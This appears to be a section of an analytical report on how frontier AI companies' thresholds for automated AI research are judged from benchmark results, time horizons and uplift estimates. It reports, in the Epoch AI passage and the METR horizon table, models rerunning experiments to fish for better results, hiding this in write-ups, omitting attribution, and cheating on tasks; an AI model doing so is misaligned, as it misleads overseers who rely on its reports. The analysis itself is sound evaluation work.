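Google DeepMind can also respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold, if it finds that the model is far from the critical level. It made a similar change when it revised its approach to biological and chemical weapons. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the old alert threshold, but the later Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold under the new framework. Google DeepMind says the new approach is better matched to real-world harm. That may well be true, but readers can't assume that "below the alert threshold" refers to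 the same threshold in two successive reports.

Version 3.1 also added tracked capability levels, which are lower than the critical levels and cover harm that is significant but not severe. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists them as one of the update's two main changes, along with stricter security against misuse.

Google DeepMind now puts machine-learning research and misalignment in one risk category, but none of its tracked levels covers research automation. The category's only tracked level concerns stealth, which is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness, which is the ability to discover and use facts about the setting a model works in. A model reaches this level when Google DeepMind cannot rule out that these abilities would let the model significantly undermine human control. The wording is almost unchanged from an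 exploratory misalignment level in version 3.0.

This tracked level may still catch one danger of automated research, since a model that writes a company's research code has many chances to sabotage it. But it doesn't measure how much of the research the model does. A harmless model could do most of the engineering at Google without reaching any threshold, if progress had not accelerated substantially and no team's work was fully automated. OpenAI's High level covers some of these cases, because a model can reach it by being a good enough assistant.

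### RE-Bench from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3

Google DeepMind has relied on RE-Bench more directly than Anthropic or OpenAI have. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalog of AI agents hosted at MIT, RE-Bench was the autonomy test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was below both the autonomy level and the uplift level.

The November 2025 assessment of Gemini 3 Pro used five of the seven RE-Bench tasks. Google DeepMind left out the other two because they need internet access. These tasks ask the agent to train a small language model to answer questions and to build software that helps a model solve programming problems. Both resemble ordinary AI research, so leaving them out makes the test narrower.

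The model made 24 two-hour attempts at each remaining task. Google DeepMind repeatedly drew samples of 16 attempts, which add up to 32 hours, and took the best score from each. The human scores came from the original 2024 study by Wijk and colleagues.

Taking the best attempt favors the model. If a single attempt beats the reference solution with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

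$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

For a model that succeeds in one attempt out of 20, this comes to 56%. One lucky result also has a lot of influence, because the best of the 24 attempts appears in about half of the samples if they are drawn with replacement, as is usual with this method.

A research team can use a model this way when a program scores every attempt, because the team can keep the best one. That doesn't work when an expert needs a day to judge each result. It also doesn't work for one RE-Bench task, the Scaling Law Experiment, in which the agent uses small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one. The agent doesn't see its score and can't choose its best attempt, so Google DeepMind used the average score for that task.

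Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models on three tasks and scored roughly twice as high on the other two:

| Task | Gemini 3 Pro compared with Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|
| Scaling Law Experiment | About double the score |
| Optimize LLM Foundry | About double the score |
| The three other tasks used | Similar |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Not tested |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Not tested |

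Google DeepMind showed the individual scores in a chart but described the aggregate only as "substantially below the alert threshold". The text gives no figure for the aggregate or the threshold, so readers can't tell how much the next model would have to improve to close the gap.

In Optimize LLM Foundry, the agent gets a script that fine-tunes a language model and has to make it run faster without changing the result. The reference solution scores 1, so a doubled score beats it if the old score was 0.6 but not if it was 0.4.

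Gemini 3 Pro would not have reached the automation level even if it had beaten the human reference on this task, because a team that improves AI also has to decide what to train, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and work out why. A model can also do very well on one task and still average below the human reference. For example, a model that scores 1.6 on one task and 0.6 on each of the other four has an average of 0.8.

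### From one score to two verdicts

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither level. When it can't rule out that a model has reached any critical capability level (CCL), it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. It did not use this label for Gemini 3 Pro's research abilities, so it was treating the RE-Bench result as ruling out both levels.

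For the automation level, that inference is reasonable. It assumes that Google's research teams do at least some work like the RE-Bench tasks, which is very plausible on the demanding reading of "any team". The tasks are also easier than the teams' actual work in important ways, because they come with a clear goal and the model gets 16 attempts. A model that still does badly on them is very unlikely to be able to replace a whole team.

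The main weakness is the setup. Google DeepMind used a scaffold from the original study with minimal changes, and it stopped every attempt after two hours. Some models may do much better with newer tools, or with one long attempt instead of 16 short ones. If so, the score understates what the model can do, and a low score is weaker evidence that the model is below the threshold. How much this matters depends on how far below the threshold the model was, which Google DeepMind didn't publish.

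The aggregate score is also a poor measure of whether a model can "fully" automate research. A low average rules out full automation because the model must have scored low on at least one task, but a model could have a high average and still be very bad at one of the tasks. The test would therefore be much less informative about a model that crossed the alert threshold.

The argument is much weaker for the acceleration level. Google DeepMind reasoned that because Gemini 3 Pro was below the warning threshold for automation, it was "not yet capable of substantially accelerating the rate of AI progress". This assumes that a model must come close to replacing a team before it can speed up research substantially. METR rejected the same assumption when it reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report.

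Google DeepMind's reason for having two levels also counts against this shortcut. It explains in the same report that acceleration and automation would probably appear together, but that either could increase some of the risks by itself. A separate acceleration level would be unnecessary if a "no" on automation always settled acceleration as well.

Its other, better argument is that RE-Bench covers a small part of what AI researchers do, so a model that scores low even there is unlikely to affect overall progress much. This is plausible for a model that does badly on everything. But an average score is the wrong measure here, because a model can speed up research by being exceptionally good at one thing. A model that made a company's training code run twice as fast would let the company run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Optimize LLM Foundry is a small version of that work,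 and it is one of the two tasks on which Gemini 3 Pro improved most.

That result doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro accelerated anything at Google. The script in a test may have obvious inefficiencies, whereas Google's engineers have presumably already removed most such inefficiencies from the company's own code. Showing acceleration would require measuring the model's effect on real training runs, which RE-Bench doesn't do. The outside testing that Google DeepMind reports in this part of the assessment doesn't either, because it examined whether the model could sabotage AI research.

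The acceleration level is also hard to apply because Google DeepMind carries out its full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. Some of its researchers may have used the model for a while by then, but its effect on AI progress takes longer to appear. They have to find better methods with its help, train another model with those methods and compare the improvement with past ones. A benchmark run before release can at most support a prediction about the model's effect, while the level as worded concerns what has already happened. A verdict that follows this wording will therefore nearly always be no at launch, even for a model that later transforms the company's research.

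After releasing a model, Google DeepMind requires another full assessment of a new version only if the version is materially more capable and the company believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Version 3.0 of the framework had only the first condition. Neither condition covers an unchanged model that employees learn to use far better or build better software around, yet Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from such systems. The company can check its own progress at any time, but the framework sets no schedule for these checks.

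### Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a "holistic assessment" of machine-learning research in addition to the assessment against the levels. Its main findings are that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that some components of AI research are becoming automated, though humans remain involved.

The first finding is far more direct evidence about the acceleration level than a RE-Bench score is. "End-to-end" refers to the whole process, from an idea to a better model, so the finding is compatible with large gains in individual tasks. The strength of this evidence depends on how Google DeepMind measured the pace of research and how small a change it could have detected.

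The second finding, that humans remain involved, is harder to apply to the automation level because it describes how Google works, while the level concerns what a model can do. Human involvement counts against a model having reached the level only if the model needs the help. A company might also keep people on a project to supervise a model that could manage alone.

The meaning of "any team" also matters here. If one small team's whole job is a component of AI research that models have automated, a model that does the job at a similar cost has reached the level on the lenient reading. On the demanding reading, the model is still far from the level, because other teams do work that it can't. The choice of reading hardly mattered for Gemini 3 Pro, since its RE-Bench result was poor enough to make a "no" likely either way. As models automate more of the research, the same observation can support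 either verdict until Google DeepMind says which reading it uses.

Google announced Carbon within weeks. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), published on 28 October, presents it as the company's strongest model and highlights its ability to do long tasks. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list with entries up to November 2026, includes Argon but not Carbon. Under the framework, versions that come mainly from the same foundational training run count as one model. If that is true of Argon and Carbon, Carbon needs its own full assessment only if it meets the two conditions for a new version. If Carbon is a new frontier model, Google DeepMind's rule is to assess it before its first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a small group of trusted testers.

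## One benchmark result carried through every threshold

Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had to judge the same model from the same two test results, one real and one hypothetical. The real result comes from METR, which had limited time with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR gives no exact figure because only five of the 228 tasks in its suite take a person 16 hours or longer. The hypothetical result is an average RE-Bench score of about 1, which means the model's solutions are about as good as the reference solutions.

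An exact horizon requires extrapolation. The commentary *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolated from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87 hours for Mythos Preview, which is above METR's entire interval. It also noted that Mythos Preview had completed two of three Anthropic research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. Three tasks are weak evidence for a horizon, but they suggest that 16 hours is not an overestimate for work of that kind.

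The table applies eight published threshold wordings to the two results. These are independent readings, not the companies' verdicts. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview in April, but on other evidence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind judge only their own models.

| Clause | Bridging assumptions | Strongest yes | Strongest no | What would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: entry-level researcher (dropped in February 2026) | Success on 16-hour tasks carries over to a junior's whole job | METR's timings come from people new to the work, as a junior is | The model fails about half of such tasks, and the clause says "fully" | Some months of a junior's real assignments, with nobody rescuing the model |
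| Anthropic: full substitution | Skill at engineering extends to choosing and judging research, at no more than five times the staff's cost | The model matches expert solutions on varied engineering problems | Senior staff choose the problems, and both tests supply them | Whole projects without staff, with a record of costs |
| Anthropic: doubled progress | Uplift is large enough to double the overall pace, now or in Anthropic's forecast | Anthropic only has to expect a doubling | Chips and experiments hold back faster researchers | The measured pace, and an estimate of AI's part in it |
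| OpenAI: High | The model adds as much to a researcher's work as a good engineer would | Both tests measure engineering, and a researcher can discard failures | Explaining and checking could use up the time saved | A trial comparing researchers who have the model with researchers who have an engineer |
| OpenAI: Critical, superhuman researcher | Good engineering implies better research than any person's | Many fast copies could work at once | A score of 1 only equals one expert's solution | Original findings that leading researchers rate above their own |
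| OpenAI: Critical, fivefold pace | The model has caused a fivefold pace for several months | None from these results, except that such a model might contribute | Neither test measures the pace of progress | Dates and sizes of successive generations |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Google has used the model, and the resulting speed-up is "substantial" | Faster training code allows more experiments, and Google sets no minimum speed-up | A test result cannot show that anyone has used the model | Google's progress before and after adoption |
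| Google DeepMind: automation | The tasks resemble a team's work, and the costs are comparable | Some team may do mostly this kind of engineering | Other teams make decisions that no program can score | A real team's work over some months, and Google's meaning of "any team" |

The results best support a yes under OpenAI's High level, which concerns help with engineering, the skill both tests measure. The verdict under Anthropic's old entry-level clause is debatable. The sensible reading is no under full substitution and the superhuman-researcher indicator, because neither test includes the hardest part of the work. The answer is also no under Google DeepMind's automation level, unless one team with unusually routine work is enough to meet it. The results can't settle the remaining three clauses, which all depend on the pace of progress.

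METR's wide interval hardly changes these answers. A horizon of 55 hours is still only a third of the working month that Kwa and colleagues linked to a new employee's job, and a model with a horizon of 8.5 hours could still be a very useful assistant. Moving from one end of the interval to the other would change fewer answers than moving from one row of the table to the next.

### How reliable the model has to be

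A model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success has a much shorter horizon at the reliability people expect from a colleague. If its success rate falls with task length as steeply as in the earlier example of a two-hour horizon, its horizon would be about 3.2 hours at 80% success, about 75 minutes at 90%, and about five minutes at 99%.

That last figure is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could change the result. The 80% figure also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR tried other reasonable ways of modelling the data in March, most of them lowered recent models' 50% horizons, and they often raised the 80% horizons. The gap between the two horizons may therefore be smaller than the example implies. That would strengthen the case that the model could replace a junior,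 but it would also lower the headline number.

It would be unfair to require a 99% success rate under the entry-level clause. METR's task lengths come from successful human attempts, so a person who can finish a task in 16 hours may still sometimes fail it. A better standard is the success rate of the junior whom the model would replace. An evaluator would also have to consider what happens after a failure. A junior who gets stuck usually tells someone, which takes only a conversation. If a model reports success when it has failed, someone has to check all its work, so it hasn't fully replaced the junior.

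Retrying helps only with some failures. If each attempt at a task had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed 94% of the time. But GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so retrying those would not have helped.

### Research without a score to improve

Both results come from work with a clear goal. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) warns that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. A model with a 16-hour horizon on software could have one of an hour and a half, or ten minutes, on some other part of a researcher's job. Two experiments from later in 2026 suggest what happens when an agent has to work out for itself how to reach a result.

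*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that required models to invent a training method. The new method had to beat a strong existing one at improving a language model after its main training run. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared their results with a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

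Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous count, but 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for the slower training Sol's method caused and excluded gains from outside the task's scope. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described this in its working as a way to "fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

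Newer models that probably had the human paper in their training data did better but still fell short of the paper's result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human technique, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several failed experiments. A lack of ideas therefore can't fully explain the shortfall, since these models had the idea and still couldn't make it work as well as the people who published it.

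The test is good evidence against full substitution, since some of Anthropic's researchers do invent training methods. But it is weaker than it looks because it uses a successful method as the comparison, while many methods people try fail and most of those are never published. A fairer test would give several human researchers the same chips and starting point, and count how many came close. The test is too hard for the entry-level clause, because few companies expect a new hire to invent a training method alone. The inflated write-ups matter more for that clause, because a company can teach a junior researcher to do better experiments but can't hand work to one who hides the failed ones.

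The other experiment had no fixed metric. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a certain type of model has changed. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and further credits for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

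The agents did all the engineering, with human help only for a software bug and other practical matters. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two finished papers. Most of the study's collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Both papers still got clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

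The agents' main problem was poor judgment. They began with hypotheses much like the human authors' own, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the results were poor. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer that the agents could consult rejected every draft, often for the reasons the human reviewers later gave, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Their papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review.

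Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written them and had their own favored answers to the questions. Opus 4.8 was also less capable than Mythos Preview. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out three months after Mythos Preview, they saw nearly all the same failures. That makes it less likely that the particular model or its tools caused the failures.

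The combination of complete engineering and failed research is more informative for the eight clauses than either part alone. These agents did much of the work that OpenAI's High level expects of an assistant, and they might have produced a good paper if a researcher had told them after five hours to go back and use a larger dataset. Under a clause about substituting for senior staff, no researcher would be there to give that instruction.

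There is evidence on the other side too. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later training of Luna, a smaller model, from what The Decoder describes as a fairly underspecified prompt. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, but left it out of the model's 81-page system card. Anthropic said in June that people make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in the work it gives to Claude. The *Technical primer* published in November by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes people as still setting priorities and judging which results to pursue. Both descriptions can be true, because the few decisions people make may be the ones that determine whether a project was worth doing.

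Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on steadily improving a known score. If most progress comes from improving known scores, the two test results cover more of the work than critics acknowledge, and the failures in both experiments matter less for the clauses about pace.

### How much of the job, and at what price

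*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. Current benchmarks mainly test software engineering, which is mostly part of designing and running experiments. A model that scores 1 on RE-Bench therefore has not been tested on much of AI research.

Epoch AI tried to cover a whole job by giving models the tasks its own staff do, including graphic design and planning research projects, and grading the results as it would an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November, none of six models met the standard for an employee. Epoch AI studies AI and doesn't build frontier models,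 so its tasks differ from those at Anthropic. But much of this is ordinary office work for a research organization, so the results are better evidence about the entry-level clause than a failure to write a conference paper is.

A score of 65% doesn't mean that the model has done 65% of the work, because someone who finds a wrong central figure in a report may have to redo the analysis behind everything else. Under an assistance clause, the model's value depends on how long that takes. The missing 35% is enough to stop the model from meeting a substitution clause.

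The people whose times METR uses also lack inside knowledge. A 16-hour task would take an insider between 53 minutes and 3.2 hours, going by the ratio METR found between contractors and the maintainers of its own code. For the entry-level clause, a contractor is roughly comparable to a junior in their early weeks. Anthropic's full-substitution test and Google DeepMind's automation level call for a comparison with insiders, which makes the same 16 hours much less impressive.

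Neither result includes a price, although both of those clauses have a cost condition. Suppose a task costs $1,600 in a person's wages, and each attempt by a model costs $400, including a check by another model that always recognizes a correct solution. The cost of a solution then depends on how often the model succeeds. If half of the attempts succeed, each solution costs $800 on average, half the person's wages. If one in ten succeeds, each solution costs $4,000 on average, 2.5 times the person's wages. That is within the factor of five that Anthropic allows, but hard to call "approximately comparable", as Google DeepMind's wording requires.

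Chan and colleagues recommend that companies record researcher headcount, how staff divide their time, and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than people. These records would help show whether AI is replacing researchers, but they can't rule out that it could, since a company might keep its researchers even if a model could do their work at a lower cost.

### What a model adds to a researcher's work

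Applying OpenAI's High level requires a measure of researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's effective work. A benchmark on which the model works alone can't provide one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that comes closer. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of their own active time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, a task much like one in RE-Bench. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

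That is the difference between two models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. If Opus 4.6 had already made people 1.5 times as fast on this task, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. OpenAI's baseline is 2024, when researchers had much weaker models, so a trial for its High level would need a group using that year's tools. It would also need more than one task, and preferably a third group in which each person had a human engineer's help.

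Surveys are cheaper to run but less reliable. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of the work instead, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR had expected a gap of this kind, because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of several days, even though the dashboard adds very little value.

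One of METR's questions is close to OpenAI's clause. Respondents estimate how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. An answer of two means the AI contributes as much as a second person with the same skills. OpenAI could ask its researchers a similar question about a mid-career engineer, though METR recommends also asking managers, who may be more objective. The answers could still be too high. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average, and in the 2026 survey METR's own staff, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains.

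### From faster researchers to faster progress

The clauses about pace need a further calculation. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a ten-week project, that a model makes half of a researcher's work go ten times faster. The researcher's uplift is

$$u = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.05} \approx 1.8$$

A model that did its half instantly would raise this only to 2.

Next, suppose that algorithmic progress grows with the square root of researchers' labor, because new ideas also need chips for experiments. The square root of 1.8 is about 1.34, so algorithms improve 1.34 times as fast. Suppose also that better algorithms supply half of all progress, and that the other half comes from computing power for training, which continues to grow as before. Under these assumptions, a model that makes half of everyone's work ten times faster speeds up overall progress by a factor of 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.34, or about 17%.

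With *a* for the share of progress that comes from algorithms and *b* for the exponent on labor, the overall pace is

$$s = (1-a) + a\,u^{b}$$

and the calculation also works backwards. For the pace to double, algorithms have to improve three times as fast, because half of the progress hasn't sped up at all. That takes 3 × 3, or nine times as much labor. For a fivefold pace, algorithms have to improve nine times as fast, which takes 81 times as much labor. OpenAI's multiple is two and a half times Anthropic's, but it requires nine times the uplift.

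These figures also show how much of the job a model would have to take over. If the mix of tasks stays the same, researchers can become nine times as productive only if the model does at least eight ninths (89%) of their work and takes up none of their time. An 81-fold uplift requires almost 99%. On these assumptions, doubling the pace requires a model that is fairly close to replacing the researchers. It could still fall short of replacing them, as in the case METR raised in its review of Anthropic's Risk Report, where models do nearly everything and people only choose the direction.

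None of the assumptions is secure. The next table assumes the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff estimated for Mythos Preview. The second row uses the same assumptions as before, and each of the other rows changes one of them.

| Share of progress from algorithms | Exponent on labor | Pace with fourfold uplift | Uplift needed for a doubled pace | Uplift needed for a fivefold pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
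| Half | 0.3 | 1.3 | 39 | About 1,500 |
| Half | 0.5 | 1.5 | 9 | 81 |
| Half | 0.7 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 23 |
| All | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4 | 25 |

The verdict on doubling can change even if everyone accepts the test results and the staff's estimate. With an exponent of 0.3, the required uplift is close to the fortyfold figure implied by Anthropic's reasoning in April, so the model is very far from the threshold. If algorithms supply all of the progress, the same fourfold uplift is exactly enough to double the pace. The model remains far from a fivefold pace in every row.

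### Kwa's estimate from lines of code

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to replace the staff's estimates with something a company can count. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI didn't help with the other half, and that code and other work combine according to the Cobb-Douglas formula from economics. Under these assumptions, uplift is the square root of eight, about 2.8.

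That is well above the 1.8 from the earlier calculation, because Kwa lets researchers change their mix of tasks. The earlier calculation holds that mix fixed, so faster coding can at most double the amount of code people write, because the rest of their work limits them. If Anthropic's code output really rose eightfold, the mix must have changed. This is a serious objection to the earlier calculation, and it suggests that uplift is higher.

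Kwa also varied the assumption about how easily code can substitute for other research work, and the estimate stayed between about 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5.

Kwa's estimate is weakest in assuming that a line of code written in 2026 is worth as much as an older one. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range reduces the estimate from 2.8 to about 2. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. The real increase in code would then be about 2.5-fold, and the estimate, which is the square root of that increase, would fall to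 1.6. But a modest 1.3-fold gain on work other than coding would raise the original estimate from 2.8 to 3.2.

Kwa converts uplift into the pace of research with a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which labor has an exponent of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. An uplift of 2.8 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. That 3.5 is much less than nine mainly because Kwa applies the formula to AI progress as a whole. If the formula describes only algorithmic progress, and algorithms supply half of the total, doubling total progress takes an uplift of about 7.4. Anthropic's clause concerns AI's overall capabilities, so an evaluator has to decide whether the formula describes all AI progress or only the algorithmic part before comparing its output with the threshold.

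### Cotra's estimate from observed progress

Cotra worked in the opposite direction, starting from METR's November finding that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra then asked how much faster researchers must have become if AI was the cause. Because training compute supplies part of the progress, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widened this range to between two and three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it. Labor and experiment compute count about equally in Cotra's model, so the uplift has to be the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or roughly four to nine.

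The simple model leaves out that ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, which happens twice as fast at twice the pace. Before AI contributed much, growth in staff and chips made up for this and kept progress steady. Sustaining a faster pace therefore requires labor to grow faster too. Cotra estimates that after several months at the doubled pace, the required uplift is about ten, but stresses that it could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about twelve from internal models at the time. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because Cotra's range is wide and people often overestimate their own gains.

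The two calculations answer different questions. Only Kwa's can give a negative answer, because it starts from evidence about researchers and doesn't assume a particular pace. Cotra's starts from the doubled pace and can show only whether AI is a believable explanation for it. Both questions matter under Anthropic's clause.

### Other objections to the simple model

An uplift of ten in Kwa's and Cotra's sense means that each researcher thinks, reads and types ten times as fast. This is a different increase in labor from having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate each other's work and spend much of their time in meetings. Running more copies of a model may be more like adding researchers, while shortening the wait for each answer may be more like speeding them up. An evaluator who takes an exponent from the history of growing research teams and applies it to faster individuals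 will probably underestimate the effect on progress.

The simple model also assumes that computing power continues as before and that only labor speeds up research. Kwa points out that computing power is tripling every year. If in two years it grew eightfold and uplift reached 3.5, Greenblatt's formula would put research at 5.1 times its old speed, although AI's help alone would only just have doubled that speed. By Cotra's reasoning, 5.1 is too high, because past growth in chips was already needed to keep research at a steady pace as ideas became harder to find. But the example shows why the cause of a speed-up matters under OpenAI's fivefold indicator.

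Finally, the model measures hours saved, not the quality of the work. An AI system could speed up progress without saving any time if it had an idea that no human researcher would have had. A careless system could lead a company into months of work on a false result, even if it saved researchers hours. Epoch AI's test shows little sign of such original ideas so far, and the inflated write-ups suggest that the danger of false results is real. An evaluator who converts hours saved directly into uplift would miss both effects.

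## Proposals to write the threshold as a number

All of these calculations rely on disputed steps to get from a test score to a verdict. A developer could try to avoid those steps by setting the threshold at a time horizon of a given number of hours. Nobody would then have to decide whether a 16-hour time horizon amounts to a junior researcher or a doubled pace of progress. METR and Anthropic have both used such numbers, and a critic of OpenAI has proposed another.

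### METR's levels of concern

In its 2025 evaluations of OpenAI's models, METR defined the danger as a speed-up rather than a horizon. It would worry about a model that made AI researchers more than ten times as fast as without AI, or that set off a rapid intelligence explosion in some other way. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 and measured a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. According to OpenAI, METR tentatively concluded that a tenfold speed-up was unlikely. It thought this held "with some margin" and would still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

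METR also pointed out that a company can use a model for research before releasing it, so if METR had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed. In November 2025 it therefore estimated how capable OpenAI's models might be six months later. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a measured horizon of two hours and 42 minutes. METR projected this forward using a range of plausible growth rates estimated from OpenAI's earlier models. To allow for models already in internal use, it assumed that OpenAI had reached the measured horizon 60 days earlier. It used the figure that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded, which was 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. Most other ways of projecting the trend gave less than 20 hours, and METR judged that even 20 hours was below the level needed for a catastrophe.

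METR reasoned that researchers working ten times as fast can spend at most a tenth of the old time on each task. It thought that reviewing, correcting and understanding a model's code would take more than that, at least in some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would require models that people hardly need to check. A model with a 20-hour horizon wouldn't be reliable enough, because its 80% horizon would probably be about five hours, so it would still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks. METR had also seen models solve hour-long coding problems but make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

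This is a good argument that 20 hours is too low, but it doesn't give a number that is high enough. Checking limits the speed-up, and a horizon doesn't measure checking. If checking takes 15% of the time the work used to take, the speed-up can't exceed 6.7 times, however long the horizon gets. Outsiders also can't follow the whole derivation of the 20-hour figure, because METR justified it partly with confidential information from OpenAI.

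*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes an interview in which a researcher at a leading AI company recalled a higher figure. The researcher said METR had listed a 40-hour horizon as an important benchmark, perhaps five doublings away. The remark is second-hand and doesn't connect 40 hours to any particular speed-up, so it is weak evidence of where METR set its threshold.

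METR's tests were better suited to showing that a model was below these levels than that it had reached them. To see how far its suite could measure, METR calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. This horizon was about ten hours, or 15.5 hours without seven tasks that METR suspected were broken. METR also had two tasks of more than 20 hours that people scored by hand, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each. These results were enough to conclude in 2025 that the model was below these levels, but two tasks could hardly have shown that a model had reached them.

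By March 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is longer than METR's cautious projection for April. The projection was only for OpenAI's models and used the older task suite, so the result doesn't refute it. The interval for Mythos Preview included both 20 and 40 hours, so the measurement couldn't show whether the model was above or below either level.

In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a worse problem. METR (2026) calculated the model's horizon in three ways, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated:

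| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Against 20 hours | Against 40 hours | Against two working months (334 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below | Below | Below |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above | Above | Below, but the interval extends far past it |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Above | Above | Unclear |

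The choice between counting cheating as success or as failure mattered much less in November. Counting it as success raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon from two hours and 42 minutes to three hours and 50 minutes, a factor of 1.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the factor is at least 24. A policy could define cheating as failure in advance, but a model could then stay below the threshold because it cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly.

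METR regarded none of the three figures as robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. METR has since proposed, in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, directly analyzing how much AI automation speeds up the growth of capabilities inside a company. It doesn't say there that it has withdrawn its horizon levels.

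On that question, METR's tenfold line may be close. If algorithms supply half of all progress and labor has an exponent of 0.5, as in the earlier example, a tenfold uplift makes overall progress about 2.1 times as fast, close to Anthropic's doubling. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a twelvefold uplift, which is already above METR's line. People tend to overestimate their gains, so the true figure could easily be below ten, and a longer horizon wouldn't show whether it is.

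### Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour checkpoint

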